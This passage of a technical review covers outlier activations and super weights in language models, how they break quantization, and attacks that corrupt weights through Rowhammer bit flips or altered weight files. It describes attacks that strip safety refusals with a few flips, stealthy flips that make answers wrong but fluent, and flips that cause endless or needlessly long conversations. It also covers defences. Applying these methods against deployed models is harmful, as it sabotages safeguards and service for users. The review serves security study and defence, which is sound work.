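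These sets may be related to super weights. Most of the critical neurons are in the feed-forward block's down-projection, as are super weights. Llama-3.2-1B has four super weights, which connect one neuron to four dimensions, and Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The matching counts could be a coincidence, but both results would also make sense if the critical neurons are the block's outputs in those four dimensions. The model would then fail only after losing all four, because normalization rescales whatever remains, so even one surviving massive activation could supply the first token with a constant key.

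In that case, the redundancy would be weaker than it looks, because all four outputs would depend on a single neuron and a fault in it could remove them together. Mao and colleagues' finding that one neuron dominates the step-up block's output in this model is consistent with this. Zeroing that neuron alone and measuring perplexity would test it.

### Differences between model families

A model can also survive the loss of a critical weight or expert because its attention heads don't depend on massive activations. In the gpt-oss models, learned attention sinks may have made these activations unnecessary. The sinks didn't prevent extreme values in gpt-oss-20b, where Aleksandrov and colleagues found two super experts with outputs as large as 43,000 and 52,700, compared with at most 800 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

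On the comment-labelling task, removing the super experts from the unadapted Qwen model lowered its score from 0.466 to 0.328, the score a model would get by always returning an empty answer. The unadapted gpt-oss-20b scored 0.631 with its super experts and 0.660 without them. Aleksandrov and colleagues also trained some versions of gpt-oss-20b with learned keys and values added to every layer. This training alone reduced the outputs of both super experts by more than 95%. Those versions worked as well as before and put more of their attention on the learned sink and the rest of the text.

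The comparison covers only one task, and the two models differ in much more than their sinks. Removing the super experts also lowered the score of one adapted version of gpt-oss-20b from 0.784 to 0.726. A stricter test would be to train two mixture-of-experts models that differ only in whether they have learned sinks, and remove the super experts from both.

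## How outliers make quantization fail

The ablations described so far were deliberate, but developers can also break a model by accident when they quantize it, which means storing or computing with fewer bits per number. Developers routinely quantize models to save memory. A model with 175 billion parameters needs about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per number and only a quarter of that at 4 bits. Storing the weights in fewer bits also makes the model faster, because the hardware must read them from memory for every generated token, according to Jokar's (2026) survey of 200 works, *Transforms for LLM Quantization*. The main obstacle to quantizing a model to 4 bits is a handful of extreme values.

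### Rounding with a shared scale

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each value with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

$$Q(x) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}(x/\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|x|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits, and the maximum is taken over all values that share the scale. Using 8 bits gives 127 steps on each side of zero, and using 4 bits gives 7.

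Suppose someone stored LLaMA2-7B's residual stream in 8 bits with a single scale. The largest value is 2,622, so the step is 2,622/127, or about 20.6, and everything smaller than 10.3, including the typical value of 0.2, rounds to zero. The four massive activations hardly change (1,547, for example, becomes 1,548). This is the reverse of the ablation experiments, because it keeps the outliers and zeroes nearly everything else.

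How far the damage spreads depends on which values share a scale. The small grid that introduced outlier features and massive activations shows this. Its first token has a massive activation of −1,270 in dimension C, and every token has a value near −10 in dimension B. The second token, "is", comes out as follows:

| Rounding | Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.6 | −11 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
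| 8 bits, one scale for the grid | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 bits, one scale per token | 0.087 | −0.61 | −11 | 0.52 | −0.43 |
| 4 bits, one scale per token | 1.57 | 0 | −11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 bits, one scale per token, B kept apart | 0.086 | −0.60 | −11 | 0.51 | −0.43 |

When the whole grid shares one scale, the first token's massive activation erases the content of another token. Giving each token its own scale prevents this, but it doesn't help with the outlier feature in dimension B, because every token has a large value there and so gets a coarse step.

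*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of scaling activations when rounding them to 8 bits in OPT-66B, a model from Meta. The model's average accuracy on four tests was 69.5% before quantization. It fell to 33.1% with one scale for everything and 32.9% with one per token, both close to guessing, but was 69.4% with one per dimension. The problem in this model was therefore outlier features rather than massive activations.

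A separate scale for each dimension is impractical because each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over dimensions, and fast integer hardware computes the whole sum before it multiplies by any scale. The hardware can therefore apply a scale that belongs to a token or to a column of weights, because every term in the sum shares it, but not one that differs between terms.

Real systems also usually quantize the normalized copy of the state that enters each block, not the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, normalization shrinks the first token's largest value from 2,622 to 55, while an ordinary token's values have a root mean square of 1. If both tokens share one scale, the quantization step is 0.43 at 8 bits, which is coarse but preserves some of the ordinary token's content. At 4 bits the step is 7.9, and every value smaller than 3.9 in magnitude rounds to zero.

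The input to the down matrix is not normalized, so nothing keeps its values small. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) reports values above 1,000 there in the second and second-to-last layers of LLaMA2-7B. Those layers contain the step-up and step-down blocks, so the large values probably belong to the neurons that write and cancel the massive activations.

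### Keeping outliers in higher precision

The first widely used remedy was LLM.int8(), from 2022. It splits each sum into two parts:

$$\sum_{j \in O} x_j w_j + \Delta_x\Delta_w\sum_{j \notin O}\bar x_j\,\bar w_j$$

The set $O$ contains the outlier dimensions, which stay in 16 bits, and the bars mark values rounded to 8-bit integers. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues found that ordinary 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than the 14.59 of a quantized model half the size. Using separate scales for each token and each column of weights lowered it only to 16.48, but keeping the outlier dimensions in 16 bits brought it back to 12.45.

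The 16-bit part covers only about 0.1% of dimensions, so it uses little memory. But it slows the model down, because the hardware has to run two kinds of multiplication and combine the results. Models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters could run slower than they did without quantization. According to Jokar, this is why most later methods kept a single low-precision multiplication and looked for ways to make the outliers fit the low-precision format.

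Yu and colleagues reduced the number of exceptions to a few individual values. They set aside the massive activation, rounded everything else and then put it back, which made plain round-to-nearest competitive with SmoothQuant. They did the same with super weights. If a super weight shares a scale with its neighbours, either the step is so coarse that it erases the neighbours, or the range is clipped and the super weight is reduced. Holding out the super weight avoids both problems, so they could share scales among much larger blocks of weights.

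*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that compression can raise a model's loss even when it preserves the super weight. The method it studied reproduces the super weight in LLaMA2-7B but leaves small errors in the near-zero weights beside it. These weights multiply a neuron whose enormous value at the first token magnifies the errors. A single column of weights accounts for 0.020 of the 0.067 that compression adds to the loss. Storing four such columns in 16 bits adds 0.00003 bits per weight, averaged over the model. In some Llama and Qwen3 models, *Float8@2bits* (2026) keeps the whole down matrix at 8 bits if it detects a super weight there.

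### Moving scale from activations to weights

SmoothQuant leaves no exceptions in higher precision. It divides each dimension of the activations by a constant $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, so the product stays the same:

$$x_j w_j = \frac{x_j}{s_j}\,(s_j w_j), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

Xiao, Lin and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the activations and weights of each dimension the same maximum. If activations reach 60 in an outlier dimension and 1 in an ordinary one, and both have weights up to 0.6, the maxima after scaling are 6 and 0.77. The ratio between the activation maxima falls from 60 to its square root, 7.7, but the weight maxima, which were equal, now differ by the same factor.

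The method worked at 8 bits on models with up to 530 billion parameters, with negligible loss of accuracy, but it fails at 4 bits, where LLaMA2-7B's perplexity rises from 5.47 to 83.12.

In *Rotated Runtime Smooth*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) give three reasons why dividing each activation dimension by a constant fails. First, the constants come from sample texts and may not suit a new one. Second, the scaling makes the weights harder to quantize. Third, a massive activation at one token makes its dimension's constant large, and dividing by that constant pushes the dimension toward zero at all the other tokens. Scaling relies on a dimension being about equally large at every token, which is true of outlier features but not of massive activations.

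### Rotating the residual stream

Rotation changes the coordinates in which the rounding happens. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, then $RR^\top$ is the identity and

$$(hR)(R^\top W) = hW$$

for any state $h$, written as a row, and any weight matrix $W$. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) applied this to a whole model in *QuaRot*. They multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$. RMSNorm doesn't interfere, because rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged:

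$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(hR) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\,R$$

Rotating the model requires first folding the learned scales into the next matrices. Apart from rounding, the rotated model gives the same output as the original for every text. Rotating the residual stream adds no work at run time because the rotation is already part of the stored weights. Some rotations inside the blocks must still be computed at run time, including one just before the down matrix.

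Ashkboos and colleagues use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a lone value of 2,622 turns into 4,096 values of

$$\frac{2622}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{2622}{64} \approx 41$$

in magnitude. An outlier feature spreads out in the same way at each token. With rotation and a careful method of rounding the weights called GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for errors already made, LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 6.10 at 4 bits. The 70-billion-parameter version rose from 3.32 to 3.79.

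Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA2-7B and found that the best and worst 4-bit models differed by 13 points of accuracy. With random Hadamard rotations, accuracy still varied by six points. Since all these models compute the same function before rounding, the differences come entirely from how well the rotated numbers fit the quantization grid. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the rotation, which left the 4-bit model 2.9 points below the original.

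### Why massive activations are harder to rotate away

At the first token in LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations have magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547. After rotation, they add together in half of the coordinates, giving magnitudes near (2,622 + 1,547)/64 = 65, and partly cancel in the other half, giving magnitudes near (2,622 − 1,547)/64 = 17. Czakó and colleagues derived this clustering for the general case and observed it in their measurements.

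A rough calculation shows what 4-bit rounding does to this token. As before, assume that all its other values have a combined length of 38.4. The last column gives the squared rounding error as a share of the token's squared length:

| Treatment | Largest value | Step | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 2,622 | 375 | 0.04% |
| Hadamard rotation | 65 | 9.3 | 0.09% |
| Random rotation | About 176 | About 25 | About 2.3% |

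Without rotation, the small values round to zero and one large value, 1,547, is off by about 49. With a Hadamard rotation, the step is much finer, but about 2,000 coordinates near 17 all round to 19. A generic random rotation is far worse because it spreads the outliers unevenly. The rotated coordinates resemble draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 48, and the largest of 4,096 such draws is typically about 3.7 standard deviations.

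Xiang and Zhang (2024) observed much the same pattern in *DFRot*. Both kinds of rotation greatly reduced the error for ordinary tokens in Llama-3-8B. For the token with massive activations, a random rotation greatly increased the error, while a Hadamard rotation reduced it only slightly. (Whether the Hadamard error ends up a little above or below the original depends on where the clusters fall on the grid.)

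Xiang and Zhang then kept only the tokens with massive activations in 16 bits, often fewer than one in a thousand:

| Model and rotation | All tokens at 4 bits | Massive-activation tokens at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, random | 7.96 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Hadamard | 6.27 | 6.17 |
| Llama-3-8B, random | 10.54 | 7.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Hadamard | 8.20 | 7.82 |

The difference between the rotations disappears. In LLaMA2-7B with a random rotation, errors at the few tokens with massive activations account for 1.79 of the 2.49 points that quantization adds to perplexity. This is the most direct evidence that these tokens are a weak point in practice as well as under ablation, although the damage is far from a collapse. An error of a few percent in their states affects the whole text, presumably because attention heads throughout the model rely on the constant key they supply.

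The input to the down matrix has the same problem. In the two layers of LLaMA2-7B with values above 1,000, Czakó and colleagues found that rotation made the quantization error worse than no treatment at all. Their solution is to apply SmoothQuant's scaling first and then rotate. If a neuron has the value $o$ and its weights reach at most $w$, the largest rotated value falls from about $o/\sqrt d$ to

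$$\sqrt{\frac{o\,w}{d}}$$

There are 11,008 neurons, so with $o = 1{,}000$ and $w = 1$ the largest value drops from 9.5 to 0.3. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025) tested the combination on complete models in *SmoothRot*. It improved LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 8.33 to 7.51 with round-to-nearest weights. With GPTQ, a more complex way of rounding the weights, perplexity was 6.11 with or without the combination.

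### Results at 4 bits

Xiao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Smoothing with Closed-Form Rotations for W4A4 Large Language Model Quantization*, calculate a rotation directly from the position and size of the outliers instead of training one. They call the method SingleQuant and compare it with earlier ones, using 4 bits for both weights and activations:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | Llama-3-70B perplexity |
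|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 5.47 | 2.86 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 9.60 |
| QuaRot, round-to-nearest weights | 8.56 | 55.44 |
| QuaRot, GPTQ weights | 6.10 | 6.60 |
| SpinQuant, GPTQ weights | 5.96 | 6.21 |
| SingleQuant, round-to-nearest weights | 6.12 | 4.71 |

On Llama-3-70B, SingleQuant reached 76.3% accuracy on six tests, compared with 79.95% for the unquantized model. But results for this model vary widely between papers. Yi and colleagues report a perplexity of 49.73 for QuaRot with GPTQ, which was reported elsewhere as 6.60, and about 500 for SmoothQuant. They found that the rotated outliers in Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B have similar distributions, yet QuaRot's perplexity on the newer model was only 6.46, so the size of the outliers alone doesn't determine how much harm they do.

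Rotation also works on very large models. *ThinQuant* (2026) trained a rotation for Llama-3.1-405B in just over two hours. But a model can have low perplexity and still be seriously damaged. In one test in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), rotation lowered a 4-bit model's perplexity from 31,098 to 31.8 and raised its score for continuing repeated patterns from nearly zero to 0.84, but its score for retrieving information from the text reached only 0.19.

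Many models now avoid the problem more simply by giving each small group of values its own scale. A group has 16 values in the NVFP4 format and 32 in MXFP4, so a massive activation can degrade at most 15 or 31 other values in its group. Jokar found that the leading mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 use such groups without rotation, keep their most sensitive matrices in higher precision, and in some cases account for quantization during training.

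Rotation can even be harmful with these formats, because it spreads the outlier from its group to all the others. *FLAMIA* (2026) tested this on attention with outlier dimensions in the keys. Rotation lowered the cosine similarity between the exact and the quantized output from 0.937 to 0.857 in NVFP4, but raised it from 0.749 to 0.816 in MXFP4, whose scales are coarser because they must be powers of two. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found smaller effects in the same directions. In Llama-3-8B, NVFP4 without rotation lowered average accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.8%.

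The number of dimensions rotated together also affects accuracy. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that rotating the whole state makes MXFP4 less accurate. *DuQuant++* (2026) rotates only within each group of 32, after scaling, which keeps the outlier within its group.

### A direction rather than a coordinate

Rotating LLaMA2-7B's residual stream removes its massive activations. The largest value at the first token is then about 65, below the cutoff of 100, and no coordinate is an outlier. Apart from rounding, the rotated model computes the same function as the original, so it must still depend on whatever the massive activations provided.

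Rotation preserves the state's length, about 3,044, and its angles to the states of other tokens. The state points almost entirely along dimensions 1415 and 2533 in the original model, but in the rotated model it is spread across all 4,096 dimensions, with magnitudes about four times as large in half of them as in the other half. The attention heads still compute the same constant key from it, because their weights have rotated too.

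The original and rotated models respond differently when single coordinates are zeroed. Zeroing the largest coordinate of the rotated state removes only 0.05% of its squared length and would probably do little harm. Repeating the original experiment requires subtracting the state's components along the two rotated directions, which changes every coordinate. This must cause the same collapse, because the two models are mathematically equivalent. The model depends on the state's nearly fixed value along a direction, which training aligned with a single coordinate.

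Searching for large coordinates can therefore miss this kind of dependence. Some quantization methods already work with directions. According to *PLoQ* (2026), an earlier method called ResQ keeps an eighth of the directions at 8 bits and the rest at 4. PLoQ treats 224 fixed directions separately and adds up to 32 more for each prompt.

The distinction also affects which faults can break the model. Rotation spreads a super weight across 4,096 stored numbers, each 1/64 of its size, so losing any one of them should matter much less than losing the original weight. But rotation can't spread out the neuron that the super weight multiplies. SiLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation has to come after it, as QuaRot's does. If one neuron produces the massive activations, as seems to be the case in LLaMA2-7B, setting that neuron to zero would remove them from the rotated model as it would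 from the original.

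## Sabotage and denial of service through corrupted weights

A super weight is a practical single point of failure only if an accident or an attacker can change it. Attackers have two main routes to a model's stored weights, and the simpler one is through the weight file. Anyone with write access to the file can change any weight in it, and an attacker can also publish an altered copy for others to download.

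The other route is to corrupt the weights in the memory of a running machine. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to some cells flips bits in neighbouring cells, even if those belong to someone else's program. An attacker who exploits it needs only an ordinary account on a machine the victim also uses, such as a cloud server whose GPU is shared among several customers.

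### Bit flips on real hardware

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to cause Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They produced eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. With error correction turned off, a single flip cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

A year later, the same group and one new colleague obtained far more flips. *GPUHammer* reported about 16 per gigabyte, while *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs. The group used these flips to crash GPUs and take control of the machine, not to damage a model. Both papers report flips in GDDR6 memory, whereas data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use a different type.

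There is less hardware evidence for language models. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) classifies PrisonBreak, an earlier study, as a physical rather than simulated attack on language models in GPU memory. According to *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), PrisonBreak made models comply with harmful requests after 5 to 25 bit flips and left their other abilities almost intact. The attack sabotaged a safety feature rather than causing the models to collapse, and neither paper's description of it mentions outliers.

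Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report a physical attack on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which one bit flip lowered accuracy from 73.5% to zero. The paper gives few details of the memory hardware and reports the attack's success rate inconsistently, as 100% in one place and about 96% to 98% in another. It identifies the attention and output layers as the most sensitive, but its table shows the lowest accuracy after flips in the feed-forward blocks. Super weights are also in feed-forward blocks, but the paper doesn't discuss outliers, so it is weak evidence of a link between these failures and outliers.

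### What one flipped bit does to a number

The 16-bit floating-point format FP16 stores a number as a sign bit $s$, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If $e$ and $m$ are the values of the exponent and fraction bits, an ordinary weight is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \Big(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\Big)$$

For a weight of 0.02, $e$ is 9. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it raises $e$ to 25 and multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. The result is about 1,311. Other bits and formats behave very differently:

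| Format | Flipped bit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | 0.02 | 1,311 |
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | 3 | 0.00003 |
| FP16 | Sign | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| FP16 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.02 | 0.01999 |
| BF16 | Top exponent bit | 0.02 | About 7 × 10³⁶ |
| INT8 | Top bit | 3 steps | −125 steps |

BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and so covers a much wider range. INT8 stores a whole number of quantization steps between −128 and 127.

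A bit flip can destroy an existing outlier or create a new one. Shrinking a super weight to almost nothing has the same effect as setting it to zero, which left Llama-7B unable to write coherent text. If a flip instead raises an ordinary weight from 0.02 to 1,311, and that weight multiplies an activation of 1, it adds 1,311 to the block's output. This value is as large as many massive activations, but it can appear at any token and in any dimension. Normalization then shrinks everything else in the token's state.

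Corrupting weights can create outliers even in a model that had none. The *GPUHammer* flips were in the top exponent bit of FP16 weights, so they most likely did their damage by making small weights enormous. This is an inference from the number format, since Lin and colleagues don't discuss outliers.

Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how the effect of a bit flip depends on the bit's position, although they flipped bits in cached activations instead of weights. Servers often cache the attention keys and values of a shared opening text to avoid recomputing them, so unlike most activations, they persist across requests. In software, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped each of the 16 bits of randomly chosen BF16 values in Qwen3-8B, with 150 trials per bit. Flipping the top exponent bit ruined the output in 127 of its 150 trials. Flipping the sign bit or any of the 11 lowest bits never ruined the output,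 though it often changed the wording.

If weights behave similarly, a random flip in a 16-bit model has roughly a one-in-16 chance of hitting a top exponent bit and doing serious harm, whether or not the model has outliers. In INT8, a flipped weight stays within the format's range, so it can't become 1,311, and the damage depends much more on the activation it multiplies.

### Do the critical bits lie in outliers?

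*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) directly tested the link between outlier dimensions and the damage from bit flips. In one layer of OPT-125M, most activations were between −0.2 and 0.2, but one dimension reached about 6. The same bit flip therefore changes the layer's output about 30 times as much, or more, when the affected weight multiplies that dimension instead of a typical one.

Liu and Chen simulated faults in INT8 models and verified three single-bit flips, each in a different model, that caused a collapse. Perplexity rose from 25 to 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.2 to 21,800 in LLaMA2-7B and from 6.1 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. Each flipped weight multiplied an input dimension whose largest value ranked in the top 0.3% for that matrix, and in the two larger models that dimension had the largest value of all.

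None of these weights is a super weight as Yu and colleagues describe them, because none is in a down matrix. They read from an outlier dimension instead of writing to one. In the two larger models, they also come before the step-up block, so they can't be multiplying the massive activations that this block produces. The flips may still disrupt how massive activations form, but Liu and Chen didn't measure that.

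Three catastrophic cases can't show how often flips in outlier dimensions are harmless. Liu and Chen's experiments with random flips are more informative. They flipped each eligible bit with a probability of 0.0003 in 1,000 trials per model, and counted a trial as a failure if perplexity exceeded 100. They then repeated the trials with the same random seeds on models whose activations they had rotated to spread out the outliers:

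| Model | Flips per trial | Failures | Worst perplexity | Worst perplexity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 | 12.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 | 8.4 |

None of the rotated models failed. This is better evidence for the role of outliers than the three traced cases, because rotation leaves the model's function unchanged before rounding. The test is imperfect because rotation also spreads out large weights.

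The failure rates also allow a rough estimate of how many critical bits a model has. Suppose that each failure comes from one bit and that a model has $K$ such bits. A trial then fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^K$$

The observed rates correspond to about three critical bits in LLaMA2-7B and 115 in Qwen2.5-7B, out of roughly 52 billion eligible bits in each. The LLaMA2-7B estimate is based on a single failure, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. At the estimated rate for Qwen2.5-7B, one accidental flip in its INT8 weights would have about a one-in-450-million chance of causing a collapse.

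An attacker who can choose which bit to flip is much more likely to succeed. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) simulated attacks on seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They allowed only flips that kept the changed weight within its layer's normal range, so no flip could create an enormous weight. With weights in BF16, a single flip still reduced every model's MMLU accuracy to zero, from original scores between 53% and 77%.

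A score of zero is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models had apparently stopped giving usable answers. They hadn't lost every ability, since with the flips chosen for MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 32% on ARC-Easy and Qwen3-8B scored 41%, both above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

Guo and colleagues found between 8 and 53 bits per model where flipping any one of them pushed MMLU accuracy below guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of these bits were in one early down-projection matrix, apparently in the same layer where Oh and colleagues found the source of Llama-3-8B's massive activations. Some of the bits could therefore belong to super weights, or to other weights that multiply the same very active neuron, but this is an inference because Guo and colleagues never mention super weights. When they excluded that matrix from the search, they still found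 18 critical bits, mostly in another early down-projection matrix.

After Gemma-3-12B was quantized to 8 bits, no single bit flip among the integer weights brought MMLU accuracy below guessing. When Guo and colleagues also allowed flips in the small vectors that stay in 16 bits, such as normalization scales, 22 single flips did, so most of these were probably in the small vectors. Learned normalization scales can amplify outlier dimensions, but the paper doesn't report whether the critical scales belonged to such dimensions.

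A model can thus have dozens of single points of failure under the four conditions, and protecting one super weight would leave the rest exposed. However, Guo and colleagues simulated every bit flip, so they didn't show that an attacker could flip any of these bits on a physical machine.

An attack that destroys an outlier is also easy to notice, because the model starts to produce gibberish. Xu and colleagues looked for bit flips that make answers wrong but leave them readable. In a simulation with an INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 50 flips lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o's fluency score for the answers fell only from 66.0 to 61.1 out of 100. They don't report whether the flips were in outliers. Their results suggest that an attacker who wants to avoid notice may do better by making many small changes than by destroying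 one super weight.

### Endless answers and needless questions

Denial of service can also mean wasting so much computing time that a service becomes slow or expensive. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, 2026) tried to keep mixture-of-experts models from ending their answers. A few experts in such a model are especially active when it is about to end an answer. Simulating three bit flips per expert in the router's parameters made the router choose these experts less often.

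In gpt-oss-20b, the stronger version of the attack made answers 2.8 to 6.6 times as long on average, depending on the task. Accuracy on news classification fell only from 80% to 79%. The paper calls generation "infinite" when the model reaches a limit of 1,024 tokens. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity rose above 5 million on two tasks, so some of the extra text was gibberish. The paper states that the attack was not demonstrated on physical hardware.

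These flips were in routers, not super weights. Outliers could have contributed indirectly, because removing the super experts from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B-A3B also makes those models repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Lin, Zheng and colleagues don't report whether any of the experts they suppressed were super experts.

A limit on answer length doesn't stop an attack that adds turns to a conversation while keeping each answer short. Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026), in *Asking Forever*, made models ask unnecessary questions before completing a task. With 25 simulated bit flips, the average number of turns Llama-3-8B needed for general requests rose from 1.1 to 2.7. For Qwen2.5-3B, it rose by a factor of up to 4.6. On mathematics problems, both models still needed no more than 1.5 turns on average. Another language model played the user and decided when the task was complete,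 so results with real users could differ.

Coalson and colleagues cite earlier work for the hardware step and don't link the flipped weights to outliers. They also tested an attacker who can alter the weight file. Fine-tuning 0.03% to 1% of the parameters increased the number of turns by a factor of 6.6 to 9.2, so such an attacker can get a stronger effect by ordinary training than by flipping bits.

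### Defences and their limits

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair changes. On the GPUs in *GPUThor*, each block of 16 bytes appears to have one extra byte, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Isolated accidental flips are therefore a small problem when error correction is on, but three or more flips in a block can go unnoticed. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers left error correction off by default on some workstation GPUs.

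Against a deliberate attack, error correction may only replace corruption with an outage. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000 with error correction turned on. Each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it, and recovery in a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. They also took control of the machine despite error correction.

A checksum is a short number computed from stored data that changes if the data change. A developer can compare a weight file's checksum with a trusted value before loading the file, provided the attacker can't alter the trusted value too. This check doesn't detect bit flips that occur later in memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura checked cached activations each time the server reused them. Their method caught all 120 injected flips and didn't measurably slow the server when it handled one request at a time. They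 tested it on the serving program vLLM, whose maintainers declined the proposed patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

Detecting corrupted weights does not restore their original values. Liu and Chen tested RADAR, a method that checks weights in groups of 512 and suppresses any group that has changed. In the trials with random bit flips, RADAR made all four models fail every time, because the flips affected so many groups that suppressing them destroyed the model. Those trials were much harsher than a test with one or two flips, but even after a single flip, suppressing a group that contains a super weight would cause the damage RADAR is meant to prevent.

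Another approach limits activations to their normal range. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes an earlier method called Ranger, which removes extreme values caused by faults. Massive activations make such limits less useful. A single limit for a whole layer of LLaMA2-7B would have to allow 2,622, so a fault could raise an ordinary value from 0.2 to 2,000 without exceeding it. Separate limits for each dimension would be tighter, but dimension 1415 would still need a high limit for the few tokens where its activation is massive. An upper limit also can't detect a missing outlier. That would require a minimum value for each expected massive activation.

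Reloading the weights removes corruption from memory, including the flips that Coalson and colleagues studied. It doesn't help if the weight file is corrupt or if the attacker can cause the flips again. *BitFlipScope* (2025) tries to locate the corrupted part of a model, either by comparing the model with a clean copy or by testing how sensitive the output is to each block. The evaluation used simulated single flips. The second method matters most when no clean copy is available, since otherwise one can reload the weights.

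Resetting massive activations to their stored averages repairs a model only if its weights are intact. If a super weight is corrupt, most of the damage remains, as it did in Llama-7B. Spare copies of the super weights would take only a few bytes and should repair them fully, but they wouldn't protect the other critical bits that Guo and colleagues found.

Rotation reduces the damage without needing to detect the fault. When Liu and Chen let a simulated attacker choose bit flips one at a time, perplexity exceeded 100 after 2 to 18 flips in all eight unprotected models. With their rotation, six of the eight models stayed below that level for the full 100 flips. The rotation increased the time needed to process a prompt by 5% to 14% and the time per generated token by up to 10%. It protects only the integer weights in the main matrices, leaving embeddings, quantization scales and normalization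 weights exposed. The normalization weights may hold the critical bits in Gemma-3-12B.

### How much outliers add to the risk

Outliers give almost no extra advantage to an attacker who can rewrite the weight file. That attacker can already ruin the model by overwriting large parts of it, or retrain it to misbehave. A checksum would detect a change to one super weight as easily as a change to a billion ordinary weights. Outliers also add little for an attacker who uses Rowhammer to gain general write access to GPU memory, the aim of the attack in *GPUBreach*. An attacker who only wants an outage can crash the GPU without changing the model.

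Outliers matter more to an attacker who can flip only a few bits. Even then, the top exponent bit of any weight in a 16-bit model is an easier target than a super weight. The model has billions of these bits, one per weight, whereas three super weights occupy only 48 bits, and the attacker may be unable to flip any of them.

Outliers add the most risk in models with integer weights, where a bit flip can't create an arbitrarily large number, and when attackers want to keep every changed weight within its normal range. In Liu and Chen's simulations, outliers seem to account for much of the difference between a model that fails after at most 18 chosen flips and one that survives 100. An attacker would have to make those flips on a physical machine, and most of the language-model results come from simulations that skip this step.

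## Inputs that disturb attention sinks

Corrupting weights requires access to the machine or the weight file. Most people who use a language model can only send it text, but that text determines the activations. In several models, one simple kind of text creates massive activations at tokens that would not normally have them.

### Long runs of one token

When a user asks them to repeat a word over and over, some models eventually stop and write unrelated text. ChatGPT did this in 2023 and sometimes reproduced passages from its training data. Yona and colleagues traced the failure in open models to the circuit that creates the attention sink.

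The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. A token in a long run of identical tokens also attends to others in the run, but they all have the same value vector, so their weighted average is that vector whatever the weights. The first attention layer therefore gives a token deep in the run almost the same output as a first token, and the neurons that normally add enormous values to the first token add them to the run as well.

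Any text before the run weakens this effect, because it adds different value vectors to the average. Suppose that $k$ other tokens come before $n$ repeats of a token with value vector $v$. For the last token in the run, with attention weights $a_j$,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j a_j v_j - v \Big\rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_{j \le k} a_j (v_j - v) \Big\rVert \le \frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

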